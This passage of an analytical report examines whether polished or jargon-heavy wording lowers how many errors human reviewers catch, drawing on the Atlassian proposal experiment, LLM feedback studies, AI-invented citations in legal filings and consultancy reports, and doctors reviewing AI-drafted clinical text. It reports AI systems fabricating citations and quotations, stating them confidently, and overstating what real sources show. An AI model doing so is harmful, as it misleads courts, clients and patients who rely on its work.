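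This result seems to contradict Cruz and Lombrozo's mainly because only their study included empty explanations. Bullock and colleagues described how each technology worked and replaced ordinary words with jargon. When Cruz and Lombrozo did the same to their full explanations, satisfaction fell as well. In both studies, lay readers responded less well to a sound text when it contained jargon.

Resistance would not necessarily help a reviewer. The paragraphs came from credible sources and contained no planted errors, so a reader who rejected them because of the jargon would raise a false alarm. If both findings hold for people checking a text, jargon could make lay reviewers doubt sound explanations and accept empty ones. That would be worse than a general shift towards trust or suspicion, because an employer could not correct it by telling reviewers to flag more or less.

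### Nonsense terms in published papers

Peer review doesn't always put a paper in front of people who know its vocabulary. Eriksson recalls that the physicist Alan Sokal wrote a deliberately nonsensical paper in 1996 and submitted it to *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal. The editors, who were experienced readers of academic prose but not of physics, published it.

Nonsense terms such as "vegetative electron microscopy" have also appeared in papers that were not hoaxes. Electron microscopy is a standard technique, and biologists use "vegetative" for bacteria that are growing rather than forming spores, but no technique combines the two. Like "dryholysis", the term is made of familiar parts, so a reader from another field could easily assume that it names a method she hasn't come across, though a microscopist should recognize the error.

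Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported in October that the scientific publisher IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers for "tortured phrases". These are odd synonyms that people substitute for standard terms to get copied text past plagiarism detectors, a practice older than AI writing tools. One of the papers had "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of "smart grids" and "smart homes".

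A specialist in electricity networks would probably have questioned "savvy lattices" on a careful reading. Most likely, no specialist read the paper closely, in which case the wording did not hide anything. Or a reviewer may have taken the phrase for a term from a neighbouring specialty and assumed that the authors knew what it meant. We can't tell from the retractions which of these happened. They do show an advantage of fixed terminology, because anyone who knows the standard term can easily spot "savvy lattices", much as a pilot would notice a non-standard word on the radio.

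## Whether polished wording lowers the number of errors reviewers find

Most experiments on wording measure what readers remember, how satisfied they feel or which version they prefer. Very few count the errors readers catch. In one that does, from 2026, researchers at a software company put the same two flaws into rough and polished versions of a business proposal. An older study counted the errors crowdworkers marked in chatbot answers with different tones.

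### One proposal in three versions

The software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal for a self-help website that would reduce employees' requests to IT support. The researchers had planted two flaws in the proposal. It included no way of getting employees to visit the site, and it measured success by the site's traffic instead of the number of support requests.

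Each reviewer received one of three versions at random. The first was a rough draft. The second was the draft after AI had polished it by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third was a polished draft with the line "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

Without the label, reviewers of the polished draft were 22% less likely than reviewers of the rough one to flag the missing plan for attracting visitors, and 15% less likely to flag the traffic measure. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. Yet they spent 62% more time on the review and read 31% more slowly.

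The reviewers took longer and found fewer errors, which counts against the idea that they simply looked less. Someone who trusts a document because it looks finished, or skims it because the prose is smooth, should take less time. Perhaps the business language was harder to understand and left them less attention for the plan itself.

Time is only a rough sign of attention, though, and an average can rise because some people struggle while others skim. Slower reading also explains only part of the extra time. Unless people spent the rest on something other than reading, the polished version must have been longer, by roughly 12% to 24% depending on how Atlassian calculated reading speed. Extra length could make flaws harder to find in any register.

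Some reviewers may have noticed the flaws and kept quiet. Reviewers who saw the polished draft were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised. It is awkward to tell a colleague that an apparently careful and finished proposal lacks something basic. Reluctance to do so would raise the criterion for reporting a flaw (c) without lowering sensitivity to flaws (d').

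### What the early-draft label changed

The label helps to separate these explanations because it changes what reviewers think of the draft but not how easy the prose is to read. Atlassian reports that the label, together with the request for feedback, almost entirely removed the effect of polish. The share of reviewers who rated the draft as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, not far above the roughly 15% that Atlassian's figures imply for the rough draft. Reviewers were as willing to criticise as they were with the rough draft. The label did not reduce the author's credit either, since 69% of reviewers thought she had put in a lot of effort, compared with 64% without it.

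The best reading of the experiment is probably that polish mainly made reviewers reluctant to object. If they flagged the flaws again once they knew that criticism was welcome, they must have been able to see them. This reading is uncertain, though, because Atlassian's article gives no separate figures for how often reviewers of the labelled draft flagged each flaw. The request for feedback may also have had more effect than the label. And since no group saw a rough draft with the label, the label might make people more critical of any document.

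Calling a draft early is different from disclosing that AI helped write it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 US office workers judged a hypothetical colleague's work. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend him for a high-visibility project if he disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. An employee who wants criticism therefore has a reason to write "early draft" and not mention the AI. The label would presumably stop working if people put it on everything.

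### How much one document can show

Atlassian doesn't say what share of reviewers found each flaw in the rough draft. A relative drop of 22% could be a fall from 50% to 39% or from 20% to 15.6%. If the three groups were equal, with about 300 people in each, chance would rarely produce the first fall but could easily produce the second. Atlassian calls the effect significant without giving the statistics needed to check this.

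The experiment also used only one proposal, and polishing it changed the grammar, layout and vocabulary together. If the tidy layout caused the effect, reviewers would have missed just as many flaws in a plainly worded version with the same headings, and we could learn little about formal register from the experiment.

The flaws in the experiment were weaknesses in planning, not false statements. A reviewer can find a wrong dose of apixaban by checking the text against a reference work, but to notice a missing plan, the reviewer has to think of what should be there. The experiment is therefore more relevant to omissions, such as the missing reason behind "the drug's pharmacokinetic profile", than to factual errors.

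The traffic measure was at least in the text, and business language could plausibly make reviewers less likely to question it. In an invented example, a reviewer who reads "we'll know it works if lots of people visit the page" might object that visits aren't the point, but "success will be assessed through portal engagement" sounds like a measure that somebody has already thought about.

A language model then coded the reviewers' answers. If people wrote shorter or more tactful comments on the polished draft, the model may have missed criticisms that a human would have counted. Atlassian also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for writing and sharing documents like the draft. Its advice to polish a draft and then label it suits that business, although the main finding does little to promote AI polish.

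### Confident answers and complicated ones

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied assertiveness and complex wording separately, although the two often go together in professional prose. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to write assertively, as if the model knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if it did not. Other instructions asked for "long words and technical terms, as if you are an expert", or for simple language suitable for a child.

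Crowdworkers marked whether each of 1,500 answers contained various kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 of those answers more carefully. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
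| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers flagged the cautious answers much more often than the assertive ones, which they flagged least, even though the cautious answers had the fewest errors and the researchers found errors in about a quarter of the assertive ones. Tone therefore seems to have changed how willing people were to object. The last column is not a true detection rate, however, because the crowdworkers may have flagged different answers from the researchers, including some correct ones.

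Using technical words instead of simple ones made almost no difference. Crowdworkers flagged factual errors at between a fifth and a quarter of the researchers' rate for both styles, and misrepresentations of the source material at about a quarter. This is the closest either study comes to testing jargon on its own, and it does not support the idea that jargon hides factual errors.

Complex wording may have hidden repetition from the crowdworkers. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, but the crowdworkers found it in only 3.2%. For answers with no special tone, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Readers may not notice that a sentence repeats an earlier one if both are full of long words. Similarly, Cruz and Lombrozo's participants found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon.

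These percentages are based on small numbers. The researchers' rate for assertive answers is consistent with 14 errors in 57 answers, and their rate for cautious ones with 6 in 48. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

A bigger problem is that the instructions changed what the answers claimed as well as how they sounded. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The errors in the assertive answers may simply have been harder to spot. Simplicity and assertiveness also overlapped, because simple answers came across as less assertive.

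The crowdworkers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they had little reason to be thorough because they earned 60p for each pair of answers. Their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts. With so little time, they may have judged each claim by how confident it sounded. A reviewer with more time and a reference book would have less need to do that.

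General impressions also affected their judgement in an earlier part of the study, where the researchers sometimes showed people an answer to a different question. People were more likely to mark these answers as factually wrong, even though the mismatch didn't affect whether the facts were true.

People also gave higher overall quality scores to answers that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). Companies train models on ratings like these, which may teach the models to sound confident. Although the models in this study are now more than three years old, the weakness it describes is in how readers judge answers.

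### Follow-ups and near misses

As of early December 2026, neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, though several studies address parts of the question. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, some with deliberate, serious falsehoods and others with correct facts but broken grammar. One false answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

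Crowdworkers chose the better of two answers or declared a tie, and Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. With a tie counting as half a win, the ratings imply that a correct, well-written answer would score about 59% against one with several major falsehoods and 61% against one with bad grammar. These readers apparently minded the grammar as much as the falsehoods. Twenty people with master's degrees penalized the falsehoods much more heavily, with implied scores of 83% against the answer with falsehoods and 58% against the one with bad grammar. But no answer had both false claims and bad grammar, so the study can't show whether good grammar makes a falsehood harder to notice.

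*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. Its 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did poorly, but they might have done just as badly with clumsy fabrications.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* covered only English, while *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) treats misplaced reliance as a problem in other languages too. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), people compared scientific findings in human wording with a model's paraphrases or journal-style rewrites and judged which sounded more confident. The title refers to the danger that a rewrite will make a tentative finding sound certain. If AI polishing does this, it adds an error to the draft and also gives it the confident tone that crowdworkers were least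 inclined to question.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's output in 9,830 conversations. When Claude produced something like a document, an app or code, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. The first figure resembles Atlassian's result for the missing plan. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may have had tasks where facts mattered less, or may have checked the output elsewhere, for example by running the code.

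### Readers who know the genre

Atlassian found that managers and people aged 46 and over flagged the flaws about as often whether or not the draft was polished. Workers under 30 and those in entry-level jobs flagged far fewer when it was polished. Managers have presumably read many proposals and know to ask how people will hear about a new website. The result is consistent with the finding that neuroscience experts were not impressed by irrelevant brain scans.

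This part of the experiment also comes closest to professionals reading text in their own register, and it suggests that polished wording harms them less. But dividing 903 people by age or rank leaves much smaller groups, in which a moderate effect could go unnoticed. Older workers are also more likely to be managers, so the two groups may largely overlap.

Hosking and colleagues' study has little bearing on experts. Its crowdworkers checked general topics quickly and for little pay, whereas a pharmacist who knows the correct dose doesn't need to judge an instruction by its tone.

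Scientific peer review offers evidence about specialists, although nobody planted errors in the papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of writing in scientific preprints with a formula based on sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers that did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

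Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. Yet reviewers gave those papers lower scores, so the language can't have hidden the weaknesses very well. The reviewers may have noticed the weak research, or they may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the papers down for it. The data are correlational and cannot show which explanation is right.

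Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a randomised trial in which researchers edited abstracts in their own field for an imaginary conference. When the researchers did not know an abstract's source, they made fewer changes to AI-generated abstracts than to human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. When they knew the source, the difference largely disappeared, mainly because they edited the human text less. Other experts, who decided which abstracts to accept, treated the two kinds alike.

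Fewer edits could mean that polish made the researchers complacent, or that the AI abstracts needed less work.

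## Invented citations that passed review in courts and official reports

Polishing made Atlassian's proposal look finished, and the form of a citation can similarly make a single claim look as if somebody has already checked it. To a US bankruptcy lawyer, "543 B.R. 78" means page 78 of volume 543 of the *Bankruptcy Reporter*, a series that prints court decisions. Readers tend to assume that the writer looked at that page. That assumption used to be fairly safe, because a writer could hardly have come up with the numbers without finding the case or copying from someone who had. But a language model can produce them without looking anything up.

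But a citation is also unusually easy to check. A reader checking the apixaban draft's "pharmacokinetic profile" must first work out which fact it refers to, whereas anyone with a legal database can see within a minute whether the named case starts on page 78, even without knowing any bankruptcy law. Checking whether the court wrote the words that the brief quotes takes longer, and judging whether the decision supports the argument takes longer still.

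Formal register can hide an invented citation only from someone who doesn't look it up. We could blame the register only if we knew that the reviewer would have checked the citation in a rougher draft. In some of the best-known incidents, it isn't clear that anyone reviewed the draft.

### An emergency motion with 21 corrected paragraphs

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. The firm wanted the court to act quickly, in part without notice to the other side. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, told the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations". The letter from Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) lists corrections to 21 of the motion's paragraphs but doesn't separate the AI's errors from people's.

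Many of the corrections keep the name of a case but change the numbers in its citation. For example, the firm changed the citation for *In re Soundview Elite* from volume 503, page 571 (2014) to volume 543, page 78 (2016). Other corrections change what a court is said to have found. The motion quoted one decision as finding that the defendants' conduct had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". In the corrected version, the conduct gave "cause for concern" about a party that "may move or conceal assets". The false quotation presented a concern about what might happen as a finding that it had happened, which made the case a better precedent for the motion. The firm also deleted a clause saying that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court grant relief "on an ex parte basis" (without notice), a claim anyone could have checked by reading that subsection.

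Two safeguards should have caught these errors. The firm's AI policy requires lawyers to check every citation an AI tool gives them, and the firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich admitted that the people preparing the motion had not followed the policy. The firm also has a general process for reviewing citations, which missed the AI's errors and others that seem to have been made manually. Dietderich did not explain who did this review or how thorough it was.

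Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors, and Dietderich called to thank them and apologise. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* describes Boies Schiller Flexner as an opposing firm.

Perfect legal style may have helped the errors pass review inside Sullivan & Cromwell, where the draft could be mistaken for a careful colleague's work. But the lawyers at Boies Schiller read the same wording and found the errors, and they had a good reason to look up the cases because an opponent's false citation is useful to them. Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers also missed manual errors, so a hurried check of an emergency motion explains the result at least as well as misplaced trust in AI prose, although Dietderich did not blame haste. Ignorance of the risk is a less likely cause, since the firm advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment"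 of AI, according to Above the Law (2026).

The firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found more mistakes, including wrong subtitles for reports by the UN human rights office and Amnesty International. It does not believe that AI caused these mistakes. If it is right, people make some of the same errors without AI, and a reviewer can't tell from how a citation looks whether it needs checking.

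### Two court orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes false quotations and misstated case outcomes in Neals's opinion.

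Both judges explained themselves that October in letters to the courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the policies of both Neals's chambers and the school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both said that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but that the court had released an early draft that had not been through this review.

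As far as the letters show, nobody reviewed these drafts before the courts issued them. Neither judge states whether he read the draft himself. If he did, that was a review of sorts, and it missed the errors. Otherwise the errors bypassed review, and we can learn almost nothing from the two cases about how a reviewer responds to judicial prose.

Register could still have played a smaller part. An AI-assisted draft may look final from the start, without the gaps and notes to self that often mark a person's early draft as unfinished, which would make it easier to release the wrong file. Neither judge suggests that this happened.

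Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printed copy of every cited case. This is a good remedy because somebody has to find each case, however trustworthy the draft sounds. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing, after previously telling staff about it only verbally. The written ban may prevent some errors, but it won't help anyone notice those that still occur.

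### Deloitte's invented book and KPMG's 45 citations

In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and it repaid part of its fee. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, counts that refund among the costs of made-up AI answers.

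There seems to be no public account of who checked the references, either at Deloitte or at the government department. Rudge became suspicious because he knew Crawford's work. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac likewise caught a false citation in 2025 or 2026 because it resembled one of his own preprints. According to Nature (2026), the citation listed *Nature* as the journal, but he had never formally published the paper. Both references had the right form. A reviewer can't know every source in a long report as well as Rudge and Cabanac knew these, so she has to look up the references.

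KPMG's report *Total Experience*, about companies that use AI agents to serve customers, came out in October 2025. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, published an investigation of its 45 citations. Going Concern gives the breakdown:

- 5 pointed accurately to real sources.
- 28 had paraphrased titles or false details but referred to a real source.
- 12 were too vague or flawed to identify with confidence.

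City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that 40 of 45 titles were fake. This oversimplifies the problem, because most of the 40 were garbled versions of something real. A reviewer who searched for one of those titles online would probably have found the real source and might have been satisfied.

The report also made claims about AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. They could do this without checking the footnotes because they knew what systems they had. The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, which matters because GPTZero profits from concern about AI text. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The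 Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

It is unlikely that anyone at KPMG checked the references carefully. With only 5 accurate citations out of 45, the chance that two picked at random would both be accurate is

(5/45) × (4/44) ≈ 0.01

A reviewer who looked up just two references would therefore have had a 99% chance of picking a bad one. She might have accepted a near match, but a small, careful check should still have exposed the problem. Perhaps nobody checked because the report was written in a professional style. It seems at least as likely that checking footnotes was no one's job. The cause of the errors is also uncertain, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI use as unconfirmed.

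The table compares how long each document was public before someone outside objected.

| Document | Known checks before release | Who objected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate's order | None | Defendants | 3 days at most |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | Citation review of unknown thoroughness | Opposing law firm | 7 days at most |
| Neals's opinion | None | Defence lawyers | 22 days |
| Deloitte's report | Unknown | An academic | Weeks |
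| KPMG's report | Unknown | A detection company | Over 7 months |

The delays were shorter in the court cases, probably because the opposing side must read the document closely and gains by finding fault with it. A consultancy's report has no such opponent, and its readers may even repeat its claims. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, warns that AI systems and people reuse such reports because they seem credible. Five cases can't establish the pattern, though, and the table omits documents whose errors nobody has noticed.

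### Reviewers with instructions to look

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, instructed its peer reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but invented references still got into its papers, some with "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors, according to Fortune (2026). Scholarly form can't have done much to disguise such names, so the reviewers probably hardly read the reference lists. The conference's board responded that incorrect references, which might affect 1.1% of papers, do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Reviewers who share that view have little reason to spend much time checking references.

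Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, cited invented cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. By then the lawyers knew that the citations could be false, so they are unlikely to have trusted them because of the brief's legal style. They apparently still did not look up every case.

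Examiners in Poland had a stronger reason to read closely, because their exam helps decide who can rule on disputes over public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models attempt the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears these disputes. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. The exam had 50 multiple-choice questions on the law, then a written judgment on a case, which human candidates have two hours to write.

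The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Karp and colleagues list incorrect citations of legal provisions, invented content and poor argument among the main weaknesses, even though they had built a system to supply the models with relevant Polish law. They describe a similar result in Brazil, where models did well on the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but legal specialists found the models' written petitions incomplete or incoherent.

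These texts looked like judgments, but they still did not pass the official committee. This is modest evidence against the idea that legal style keeps expert readers from noticing faults, at least when their task is to find them. It does not give a detection rate, because nobody planted a known number of errors and the committee could have failed a judgment for its reasoning while missing a wrong citation. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones might well pass. When other models graded the answers, their grades often differed from the committee's.

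### What 2,184 cases leave out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented. The database listed about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), an AI vendor's blog.

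Charlotin's database counts 2,184 cases in which somebody caught a false citation. In a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he says that he does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations in court filings. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of cases that went unnoticed. If courts and opponents had missed 243 others, the detection rate would be 90%. If they had missed 19,656, it would be 10%. The database is equally consistent with both rates. It may be growing because lawyers are filing more invented citations, opponents are checking more often, or judges have become more willing to write about the problem.

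The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a study in which the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers rose more than twelvefold after 2023. Like other counts of published errors, the study includes only the fabricated references that reviewers missed, so it can't show how many they removed before publication.

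Researchers could get a better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of court filings and recording which false ones the court or the opponent had noticed. They would still need an experiment with planted errors to isolate the effect of register, and it should also record whether each reviewer opened the source.

### Real sources, wrong claims

Invented citations may soon matter less. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", probably referring to a study published earlier that month, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). The study retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. One was Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such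 as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, although some models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models' rate of invented citations is at or near zero.

In *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested models on Thai law, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the sections they cited from memory. With a search tool, proprietary models invented almost none, but some small models that rarely or never used the tool still invented about a fifth.

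Biomedical references seem to be harder for models to get right. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates from 10.2% for the best model to 98.4% for the worst. The two studies tested different sets of models, and a country's statutes are a much smaller body of text than the biomedical literature. These differences may explain much of the gap. An organisation can't assume that its references are real just because the leading models rarely invent them. It needs to know which model its staff used and whether it searched for sources.

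A draft can cite a real source and still misstate what it says. Charlotin's database records misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones, and its entry for *Munir*, a British immigration case from November 2025, lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. The false quotation in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion belongs with the misrepresented cases, because looking up the case name would not have exposed it. As invented citations become rarer, a reviewer who looks up ten references and finds all ten may reasonably conclude that the draft is sound and stop without reading any of them.

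*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) measured one error of this kind, in which models credit real papers with things those papers had not established. It took questions that published papers had answered, changed some of the questions' main parts, and asked models how much of each new question existing work had already covered. The models' claims that a cited paper was a near match were mostly right when one part had been changed, but mostly wrong when two parts had been changed or the question had been moved to a distant field.

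The models detected most of these overstatements when asked to check each paper separately, with the full text where it was available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (87%) and 15 of 245 correct ones (6%), a sensitivity (d') of about 2.7. The two groups may have been easier to tell apart because the wrong claims came from heavily changed questions and the correct ones from lightly changed questions. A reviewer who only confirmed that each paper existed would have caught none of the 138 wrong claims.

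## Errors that doctors miss in AI-drafted messages and notes

Unlike legal briefs, most replies to patients contain no citations to look up, so a doctor checking an AI draft has to compare it with the patient's message, the medical record and her own knowledge. Hospitals use AI to draft both replies to patients, in fairly plain language, and notes for colleagues, in clinical language. Researchers have studied how doctors review each kind.

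### Four faulty replies to patients

Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with the replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

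- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that a doctor checked the content.

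Doctors missed these errors even though the wording was plain. The advice about a stomach virus was easy to understand, but only five doctors noticed that it was wrong for this child. It might have been sound for a child with a virus, so a doctor could find the error only by thinking of another diagnosis. Atlassian's reviewers faced a similar problem with the missing plan for attracting visitors.

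Trust in the AI may have contributed to the missed errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted its performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies without AI, and some might have overlooked the blood clot anyway. The miss rates alone also can't separate poor sensitivity to errors (d') from reluctance to change a draft (c).

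### Hospital summaries in clinical language

A patient's hospital discharge summary includes a "hospital course", an account of why she came in, what treatment she received and how she was when she left. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and physician-written versions for 100 admissions to NYU Langone, a New York health system. Ten residents (doctors still in specialist training) spent 10 minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each version, without being told which one the AI had written.

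The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior doctors, who also did not know the source, then compared the edited versions, with two judging each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. The table shows which version they thought had fewer "confabulations", meaning inaccurate or invented statements.

| Judgement | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 129 | 64.5% |
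| Physician's version slightly better | 43 | 21.5% |
| Physician's version significantly better | 9 | 4.5% |
| AI version better | 19 | 9.5% |

When the senior doctors saw a difference, they favoured the physician's version by nearly three to one. But they judged the AI versions more complete, and the two kinds were about equal in overall quality.

Trust in AI can't explain much of the result if the residents did not know which text was AI-generated. They may have recognised the AI's style, as the researchers acknowledge, or the text may have seemed reliable whoever wrote it. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker’s Hospital Review, however, presents the study as showing that the residents trusted the AI text and checked it less, and Small warns there that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".

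The residents seem to have edited the AI versions less mainly because there were fewer gaps to fill, a more innocent explanation than missed errors. They deleted about as much from the AI versions as from the physicians' versions (396 and 422 characters on average) but added far less (197 and 359 characters).

The senior doctors rated only the edited versions, so we don't know how many errors the residents removed. The AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could not process a whole record at once, so the system made summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The senior doctors attributed many of the confabulations to these ordering mistakes and to awkward language, which gives little reason to think polished prose was hiding them.

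NYU Langone has since linked every fact in an AI summary to the clinical note it came from. The links serve the same purpose as the printed cases that Judge Wingate now requires.

### Errors missed in both registers

Clinical wording could be part of the cause but not all of it, because doctors missed errors in plain replies too, as well as leaving some in the clinical summaries they edited. The two studies can't show which register is worse, because Biro and colleagues counted known errors while Small and colleagues compared pairs of documents, and the doctors had different jobs and different amounts of time. Neither study varied only the wording. A direct test would give some doctors the draft "Likely viral gastroenteritis, supportive care" and others "This sounds like a stomach bug, so rest and keep drinking", for the same child, who actually has ketoacidosis.

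Doctors might even read plain text less carefully than jargon. In The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital group Providence, imagines a doctor who writes "ASA 325 mg qd" and has an AI turn it into an instruction to take aspirin every day. After enough correct translations, Shah says, "you stop reading the patient part". The doctor would then miss the error if the AI took ASA for an assessment used in anaesthesia. This is only a prediction, but it is a good argument against assuming that plain text is safer to review, because an expert may treat it as a copy for someone else.

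Doctors can also follow wrong AI advice that contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category (a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks) that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

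When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Automation bias therefore doesn't need fluent language, but fluent language might make it worse. The review calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

### Two trials of faulty ChatGPT advice

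*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, along with their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

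| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

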